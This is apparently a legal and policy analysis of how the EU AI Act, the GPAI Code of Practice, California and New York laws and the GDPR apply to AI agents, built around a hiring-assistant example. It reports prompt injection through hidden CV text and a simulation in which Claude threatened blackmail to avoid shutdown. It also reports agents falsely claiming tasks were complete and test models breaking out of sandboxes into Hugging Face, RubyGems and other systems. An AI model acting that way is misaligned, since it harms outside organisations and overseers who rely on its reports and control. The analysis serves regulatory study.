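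The employer knows the assistant's permissions and the candidates, but it depends on the vendor, and indirectly on the developer, to find out why the assistant ranked one applicant above another. If the assistant is high-risk, the employer has a deployer's duties, such as following the vendor's instructions and assigning people to oversee the system. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the system. They must update this assessment if relevant elements change, which could happen often with an agent that keeps gaining tools. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

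The scoring service receives the candidates' details but may not know that its scores decide who gets an interview. Tool suppliers like this have the fewest duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that Article 25(4) can require suppliers in the value chain to assist the provider of a high-risk system. Even the company behind the mail connector might therefore have to help, but only if the assistant is high-risk. An agent with a web browser can also use services that have no contract with its vendor, so the vendor has no contractual basis for asking them for anything.

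Nannini and colleagues want the agent's provider to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. This is sound advice for an assistant with six fixed tools, but a provider could never finish the list for one that browses the open web. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many hands" problem and doubt that disclosure duties on providers can adequately address it.

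The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents, but the AI Act does not require vendors to contribute to such a catalogue. An employer choosing between two assistants still depends largely on what their vendors decide to publish.

### When the duties apply

The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, were due to start in August 2026, together with the transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

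The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The Commission had wanted to start the high-risk duties once standards and guidance were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE notes, so the duties will start even if the guidance is late. Work on agents in particular is at an early stage. On 16 November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible work stream, Uuk reports.

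A vendor can therefore sell an agent for ranking job applicants in the EU today without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems that were on the market before a cut-off date may avoid these requirements for longer, because the Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Vendors of agents often replace the underlying model or add tools, and authorities will have to decide which of these updates are significant design changes.

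## Whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements work for multi-step action

From 2 December 2027, a vendor that sells the hiring assistant for recruitment will have to ensure the assistant meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management (Article 9), logging (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). If the assistant later changes substantially, the vendor will have to assess it again.

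These articles mostly set goals, such as acceptable risk and effective oversight. They leave it to European standards, which are still in draft, to describe how to meet those goals. Much of the disagreement about agents is about whether a given sentence in the articles sets a goal that a better design could meet or assumes something that isn't true of agents.

### Risks the vendor can foresee

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate any others that appear in data collected after the sale. It must then reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic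 thresholds" set in advance.

Article 9 suits agents fairly well. Gardhouse and colleagues call it a "partial corrective" to Article 15, because agents often fail only once they are in use. They give the example of German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. Article 9's reference to "overall" risk also helps with chains of actions, because the vendor has to judge the combined effect of reading CVs, searching the web and saving notes, as well as whether each is acceptable on its own.

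Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it therefore deals poorly with harm from interactions that no provider anticipated.

Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an experiment with two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Each produced vulnerable software in under 3% of cases alone, but together they did so in 43%. The experiment concerned adversaries who combine models on purpose, so it is weak evidence about accidents. But it shows that testing each component separately can miss a large risk.

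Nugteren accepts that a provider can't test its agent with every system it might meet. But as more companies connect their agents, providers will find it harder to claim that the resulting risks were unforeseeable. Nugteren proposes that providers instead test types of situation, such as conflicting instructions or dealings with systems that have different objectives. The hiring assistant's vendor could test what happens when the scoring service returns nothing, or returns someone else's score. This approach works well for most of what goes wrong in the hiring inbox. A hidden instruction in a CV is clearly foreseeable by now, so the vendor has to plan for it.

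### What 99% accuracy means over fifty steps

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page does not specify whether a provider should measure accuracy per step or per task, although the two differ greatly for an agent.

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, regardless of how the other steps turn out. The probability that every step succeeds is then about 82% for a 20-step task (0.99²⁰) and 61% for a 50-step task (0.99⁵⁰). A vendor could truthfully declare 99% accuracy per step for an assistant that makes at least one mistake in about two out of five 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of those tasks without a mistake, the assistant could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

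Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because real errors tend to cluster. If the assistant misreads the job description at the start, it may misjudge every CV that follows. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering increases the share of tasks with no mistakes, because the errors fall in fewer tasks, but each of those tasks has many more of them. In the extreme case, with 99% accuracy per step, 99% of tasks would be perfect and 1% would be wrong at every step.

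The 82% and 61% are illustrations, not forecasts, because other effects also change the success rate. An agent reads the results of its actions and can correct some of its mistakes, which raises the rate. But later steps may be less reliable than early ones, because the model has more text to process. A vendor therefore can't calculate an agent's accuracy on a task from its accuracy on each step, and has to test whole tasks of realistic length. Article 9's thresholds allow a standard that requires such tests.

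Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more difficult objection, that accuracy presupposes a correct answer. In their example, an agent allocating scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local policy, so no single allocation is unambiguously correct. In hiring, there is a correct answer to whether a CV mentions a driving licence, but not to who the best candidate is. Article 15 also requires consistency, but evaluators usually measure this as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so the same problem arises. The relevant technical standard offers general metrics but doesn't specify how accurate a system must be, which leaves much of that decision to the vendor.

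A vendor could still test the parts of the job that have correct answers. It could also submit the same CV under different names and check whether the rank changes. This could reveal one kind of error, but it wouldn't prove that a ranking was right.

Gardhouse and colleagues think that robustness, the stability of a system's behaviour as conditions change, is the best of Article 15's measures for agents. But they argue that the Act treats it too narrowly, mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the remedy. They describe a simulated failure that a backup system would not have prevented. In the simulation, Anthropic told Claude to promote American industrial competitiveness. Claude read in company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information from those emails unless they cancelled the plan.

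The text of Article 15 is somewhat broader than its examples. It calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems, and mentions backups only as an option for providers. A wrong score from an outside service clearly falls within this wording. Blackmail is hard to describe as a fault or an inconsistency, so a regulator would do better to rely on Article 9. Some of Article 15's problems have little to do with agents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions for high-risk systems in general.

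### Security outside the model

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The applicant who hid a line of text in an email did this. The article's list of AI-specific attacks omits prompt injection, but the list follows the word "include", so it isn't exhaustive. The general duty therefore seems to cover the hidden line even if a regulator decides it isn't an adversarial example.

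It is less clear whether vendors can comply, because nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore planted instructions. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the European Commission's in-house science service, concluded that a system can still meet the cybersecurity requirement if measures outside the model reduce the risk effectively. It added that this may not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems using emerging technologies may be unable to comply.

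Nannini and colleagues also rely on a control outside the model, least privilege, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files." A vendor that wants to prevent deletion should give the model no tool that can delete.

This works less well for the hiring assistant, because its job is to send emails and rank applicants. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that existing defences don't stop an agent from causing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. The vendor can't remove the ranking ability that customers buy the product for, so it would have to show through testing that hidden instructions rarely change the ranking, or have a person check the list.

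### What a log has to make possible

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and possible substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the sale (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). This requirement is useful only if someone who reads the log can find out what went wrong.

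Finding the cause of a failure can be difficult. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which examined failures in systems with several agents. The best AI identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed over 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to annotate the failure logs, and remained uncertain about 15 to 30% of cases. Current models would probably do better, and a single assistant should be easier to diagnose. But the experts' difficulty suggests that even a complete record doesn't always make the cause obvious.

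*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs usually record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. In the hiring case, the log might show that the recruiter approved a rejection at 10:42, but not whether the recruiter had opened the CV. The model's written reasoning may not fill this gap because, as the law firm Bristows warns, it may not reflect what drove the agent's behaviour.

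Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a standard could require more detail for hiring than for a less sensitive use. A log can also be useful without showing why something happened. If it shows that 199 CVs went to an unknown address at 10:15, the employer can warn the applicants that day, even if finding the cause takes weeks.

### Six hundred approvals

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

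The simplest way to oversee an agent is to make it ask permission. Suppose the hiring assistant needs three approvals for each email: one to send the candidate's details to the scoring service, one for the ranking and one for the reply. For 200 emails, the recruiter must make 600 decisions, which take 100 minutes at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is long enough to check an email address, but hardly long enough to read a CV or notice that a score belongs to someone else. If the recruiter spent a minute on each approval instead, the job would take ten hours, the same as spending three minutes on every application without the assistant.

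*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company which has a person review each action obeys the letter of Article 14 but misses its purpose. Bristows similarly expects busy teams to approve requests without properly checking them. Both are right about the purpose, but approving 600 actions by reflex arguably fails the letter too, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and names automation bias as a danger. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that a human overseer can also become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

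The Act doesn't require human approval of every step. Article 14 requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm it. For other systems, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Nannini and colleagues take this to mean that reviewing an action afterwards can be enough, unless the action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk. They also suggest that the agent should continue with any work that doesn't depend on an action awaiting approval.

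Bristows recommends matching the level of checking to how risky and reversible each type of action is. In the hiring inbox, the assistant could file CVs without asking. The employer could decide once whether to use the scoring service, since the question is the same for all 200 candidates. The recruiter could then use the 100 minutes to check 50 candidates on the ranked list, at two minutes each, before any replies go out. Most of these should be close to the cut-off, but some should come from the top of the list, where the applicant with the hidden line would be. No one would check the other 150 individually, so the vendor would still need evidence that the assistant usually handles them properly.

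*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight people design in advance can be compatible with Article 14, although this raises the question of who should be responsible for it. Advance rules can greatly reduce how much a person has to watch, but they probably can't replace that person, because Article 14 calls for oversight by people while the system is in use.

The person overseeing an agent also needs a source of information other than the agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training data or because training rewarded it for getting around a check. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The recruiter should therefore check the sent-mail folder as well as the assistant's summary.

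Gardhouse and colleagues find a further gap between the vendor's duties and the employer's. The vendor must design oversight measures and can leave some of them for the employer to carry out, but the Act does not clearly oblige the employer to do so. The employer must appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. It must also follow the instructions for use, and this duty may be stronger than the criticism implies. An employer that switched off an approval step would seem to be in breach if the instructions clearly required it. The strength of this duty therefore depends largely on how precisely the vendor writes the instructions. Guidance can help, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

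### Stopping halfway

Article 14 also calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". In Tech Policy Press, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that this treats halting as straightforward, when an agent may act faster than a person can follow and some of its actions, such as placing an order, may be impossible to undo. In their paper with Kolt, they add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult to do for situations unfamiliar to the agent. Returning to an earlier state also requires that a safe earlier state exists.

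Suppose the recruiter notices a mistake and presses stop after the assistant has sent 90 of the 180 rejections. The assistant halts immediately, but 90 candidates already have an answer that may be wrong, and the other 90 have none. Stopping an agent doesn't undo its effects in other people's inboxes and databases, whereas stopping a factory saw usually ends the danger. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage. A stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it before the deletion.

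The criticism is right about agents as vendors often build them. But "safe state" can also be read as requiring vendors to build agents that people can stop safely. The assistant could hold all 200 replies in an outbox until the recruiter releases them, so stopping it before then would affect nobody. A coding agent could work on a copy of the database. Where no such design is possible, as with a payment that the bank can't reverse, the agent should probably need approval before it acts. However, Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor could argue that a plain off switch is enough.

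Gardhouse and colleagues also note that close oversight costs money and can remove the reason for using an agent. This is a real drawback, but the Act doesn't guarantee that every kind of agent will be worth selling.

### Changes after the sale

A provider assesses its system before selling it, but an agent may behave differently a year later. The Act deals with this through "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after market entry that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment.

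Changes the vendor planned are much easier to handle. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses changes such as a new interface, a new stop procedure or revised oversight roles. Such a change is substantial if it is unplanned and affects compliance. A vendor that assessed a calendar tool at the start can therefore add it later without repeating the whole process.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release.

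| Kind of change | In the hiring assistant | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | It chooses between tools that the vendor has documented and tested | No, if the assessment covered it |
| Continued learning | The vendor retrains the model on recruiters' corrections | Possibly, if the assessment did not cover it |
| Emergent drift | Notes from earlier rounds lead it to favour people who resemble past hires | Often impossible to tell |

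Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determines them in advance and describes them in its technical documentation. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an agent for credit decisions that builds on this rule. Only the software around the model can change, and each change has to pass a measured test before it takes effect. The work is at an early stage, since its human oversight exists only as a design and it has no mechanism for monitoring bias.

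Emergent drift is harder because nobody decides to make the change. Nugteren objects that Article 3(23) treats modifications as discrete events, when an agent may adapt continuously. Nannini and colleagues trace the problem to the EU's general product-safety rules, particularly the Commission's Blue Guide on applying them. The guide treats a software update as a substantial modification if it changes the product in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate and alters the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. This test works for a new version of a device's built-in software, but the hiring assistant's memory grows a little with every task, so there is no date on which it became a different product. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

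### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently go on the EU market. They argue that a vendor has to show that its system stays within the limits it assessed. A vendor that can't detect when the behaviour has left those limits can't show this, so it fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after the sale.

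The paper's reasoning is sound, and Article 12 supports it directly by requiring logs that help identify substantial modifications. But the word "currently" is wrong, because the requirements do not yet apply to uses such as recruitment, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page shows.

The conclusion matters more if many agents drift untraceably. In many agents, the model stays fixed during use, while the memory, list of tools and permissions change. Ordinary software can copy all three. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of them at regular intervals, comparing the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline, raising an automatic alert when the difference passes a threshold, and having a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Bristows gives much the same advice. An agent with these controls would no longer drift untraceably, so the conclusion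 amounts to a design requirement rather than a ban on high-risk agents.

Some drift would still go undetected. The vendor can save its own settings, but the scoring service may replace its model without telling anyone. Agents' results also vary by chance, so a few bad ones don't prove that anything has changed. If an assistant's failure rate rose from 1% to 2%, the vendor would need to check roughly 1,000 tasks to be reasonably sure that the rise was real. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, which found that drift in systems with several agents is measurable but develops unevenly, in ways that current monitoring is not built to detect.

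If "untraceable" includes every change that a vendor might miss for a while, almost no agent could comply. Article 9 suggests a more workable test, because it accepts some remaining risk. The vendor would have to state how large a change its monitoring could miss and explain why a change of that size is tolerable. That might be easy for an agent that sorts CVs into folders, but if the agent rejects people, a small shift against one group of applicants could affect thousands before anyone noticed.

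A defender of the Act can reply that a system that can't meet the requirements should stay off the market, like any other unsafe product. This answers the complaint that the requirements are too demanding for agents, but it doesn't help much with detecting drift, because the definition of substantial modification relies on the provider's own initial assessment. A provider with poor monitoring will find little drift and may honestly believe that its agent still complies.

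## Duties on developers of the most capable models, and the testing incidents of 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what an agent is for. A second set of duties falls on the developer of the model inside the agent and depends on how capable that model is, so these duties apply whether the agent ranks job applicants or books flights. They took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

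These duties apply to the few companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public safety or fundamental rights, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

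### What the developer has to do

Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, partly by having people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The article doesn't mention agents, and much of the harm they do is too small to be a systemic risk, such as one company's assistant forwarding 199 CVs to a stranger. But a model that readily follows hidden instructions might well pose a systemic risk if thousands of companies run assistants on it, because all of those assistants share the weakness and only the developer can retrain the model.

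The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance, while others have to show compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

The Code's chapter on safety and security deals with agents much more directly than Article 55 does. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code also lists features that can give rise to these risks, including a model's autonomy, its ability to plan far ahead and use tools, and the tools and infrastructure it can access. A developer that tested only its model's conversational replies would therefore not have done the assessment properly. The Code's security measures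 include running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), partly to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself hardly addresses, but they warn that developers' discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives examples of this discretion. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to do the task but unwilling to. This was the cautious choice, but the decision was left to OpenAI. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. This second choice matters more for agents, because reading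 the model's reasoning is one of the few ways to notice a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

The Code does make developers decide who is responsible for such choices. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These assignments should help the AI Office find out who approved a dangerous test, though not whether the approval was reasonable.

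### Which incidents count as serious

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and looks around may do none of these things.

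The Code goes further by including serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines aren't binding. The clearest duty to report a break-in is therefore in the Code, which is voluntary.

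### California and New York

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report when an agent breaks out of a test. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but reporting duties come mainly from the states.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
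|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with similar thresholds |
| In force | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | Start of 2027 |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same as California |
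| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. New York's shorter deadline will make little difference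 to this, and neither will the 72-hour deadline in Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and has a similar definition.

SB 53 improves on the AI Act in one respect by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of these assessments. A developer in California therefore can't object that the model was never on sale, and can argue only that the risk wasn't catastrophic.

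All three laws leave out most of the companies that deploy agents. The hiring assistant's vendor trained no model, and the employer only uses one, so neither has any duties under them. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, has none either. Even if a large developer made the agent's model, the loss was far too small to meet California's definition. The laws would not cover a smaller developer whose agent did the same, however many customers it had.

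### What happened in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations.

- **OpenAI** confirmed in July that two of its models had left a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September it confirmed that its agents had also used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May.
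- **Anthropic** said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. This was separate from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5.
- **Google** said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's account of the RubyGems incident is disputed. The company says its agents used the platform only to reach the internet, do harmless tasks and gather public information. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. The independent researchers who made the incident public said the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident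 de sécurité*.

The companies were also slow to tell people. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to inform the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI did so by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised.

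OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also didn't report its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

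Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the AI Act required the missing RubyGems report. That is plausible but not certain, because a four-day freeze on new accounts is hard to describe as serious harm to property, and the disruption would count only if RubyGems qualified as critical infrastructure. The AI Office has a stronger argument under the Code, which OpenAI signed and which covers cybersecurity breaches. The Office would still have to show that the agents did more than the "harmless tasks" OpenAI describes.

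Lawyers disagree even about whether the Hugging Face incident, apparently the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, had to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A developer therefore has a respectable legal argument for not reporting a lesser break-in. The Commission could largely fix this by moving the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches into binding rules.

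### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The larger dispute is whether Article 55 applied to these models. The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and ends when the developer retires the model.

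Much in the Act's text supports the Commission. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development, as well as those from its release on the market or its use. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, and they can know this before training finishes. Such early notice would be odd if the other duties began only at release.

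Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend to testing. Gori notes that the Act is a product law, so much depends on when a company first sells a product or supplies it for use. A model still in testing has been neither sold nor supplied. The Act also expressly excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions lawyers who rely on this exemption to argue that the Act does not cover the incidents.

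The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a company does outside a laboratory to gather data about how a system performs. None of these companies meant to do that, so this exception fits a planned trial much better than an escape, though one could argue that a test became a real-world test once the agent entered Hugging Face's systems.

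The two sides can be partly reconciled by reading "development" in Article 55 as the development of models that reach the market. A developer that releases a model would then have to answer for the risks it ran while building it. This reading fits both provisions, but a company that tested a dangerous model and never released it would have no duties under Article 55, whatever the model did to other people's systems during the test. That is a poor result for a law about systemic risk, and probably the best argument for the Commission's broader reading.

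The answer may also differ between incidents. Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before market entry would hardly apply to it, unless OpenAI could show that the tested version was a different model. For an unreleased model, the Commission would need to win the argument about the whole lifecycle.

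The Code offers a way around some of these difficulties. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies are keeping the commitments they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Checking whether they did so is easier than deciding when a model becomes a product. But the Code only helps developers show compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models that fall outside it. Liability law separately determines who pays for the damage.

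### What the AI Office has done

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for developers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

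The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, so the Office seems to treat the execution environment as part of the duty.

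In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

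The Commission has not announced a decision since then. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

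Timing could make fines difficult. The duties already applied when the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened in May and July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could object to a penalty for conduct in those months. The Commission would have a better case if a breach continued after 2 August, for example if a company still hadn't filed a required report or fixed a weak test environment.

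The Office's strongest powers are also poorly suited to testing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes the Office has the powers it needs, but he describes its power to restrict or recall as applying to "dangerous models placed on the EU market". A recall achieves nothing if the model is not on sale. Pandit adds that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He would like regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such limits would suit agents better than a recall because they would also restrict what the company's next model can reach.

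Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Such a team might have learned of the RubyGems incident in May, instead of four months later from outside researchers.

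How far the law applies to models in testing is contested. A duty that suits the risk does exist, mostly in the Code, and enforcement has only just begun. A formal investigation could help settle the question of scope, because any company the Commission fined could ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision.

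## Who answers for personal data as it passes through a chain of tools

The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data, regardless of the agent's purpose or its model's capability. Processing includes collecting, consulting, storing and sending data, so even a single tool call can count. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer by email address. There is little doubt that the GDPR applies to the hiring inbox, but it is harder to work out who is responsible for each call and whether the assistant should have moved the data at all.

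### Why the agent is not a controller

A controller is the person or organisation that decides, alone or jointly, why and how to process personal data. The assistant therefore can't be a controller, though it seems to act like one when it chooses to search the web for each candidate. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO warns that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors. In its view, they remain responsible because they still decide whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept.

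Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, agrees. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes it as the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) suggests assigning each party the role it would have if people did the same work. In its example, an agent notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, buys the tickets and sends the itinerary. A travel agency that did this for the employer would be a processor, so a company that supplies the agent as a service is one too.

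The comparison works less well for the tools an agent calls. A human assistant who sent 200 people's details to an unfamiliar scoring company would know about it and could tell the recruiter. The AEPD points out that an agent's calls to outside services are in effect partial outputs. They may contain personal data, and the user and the controller may never see them.

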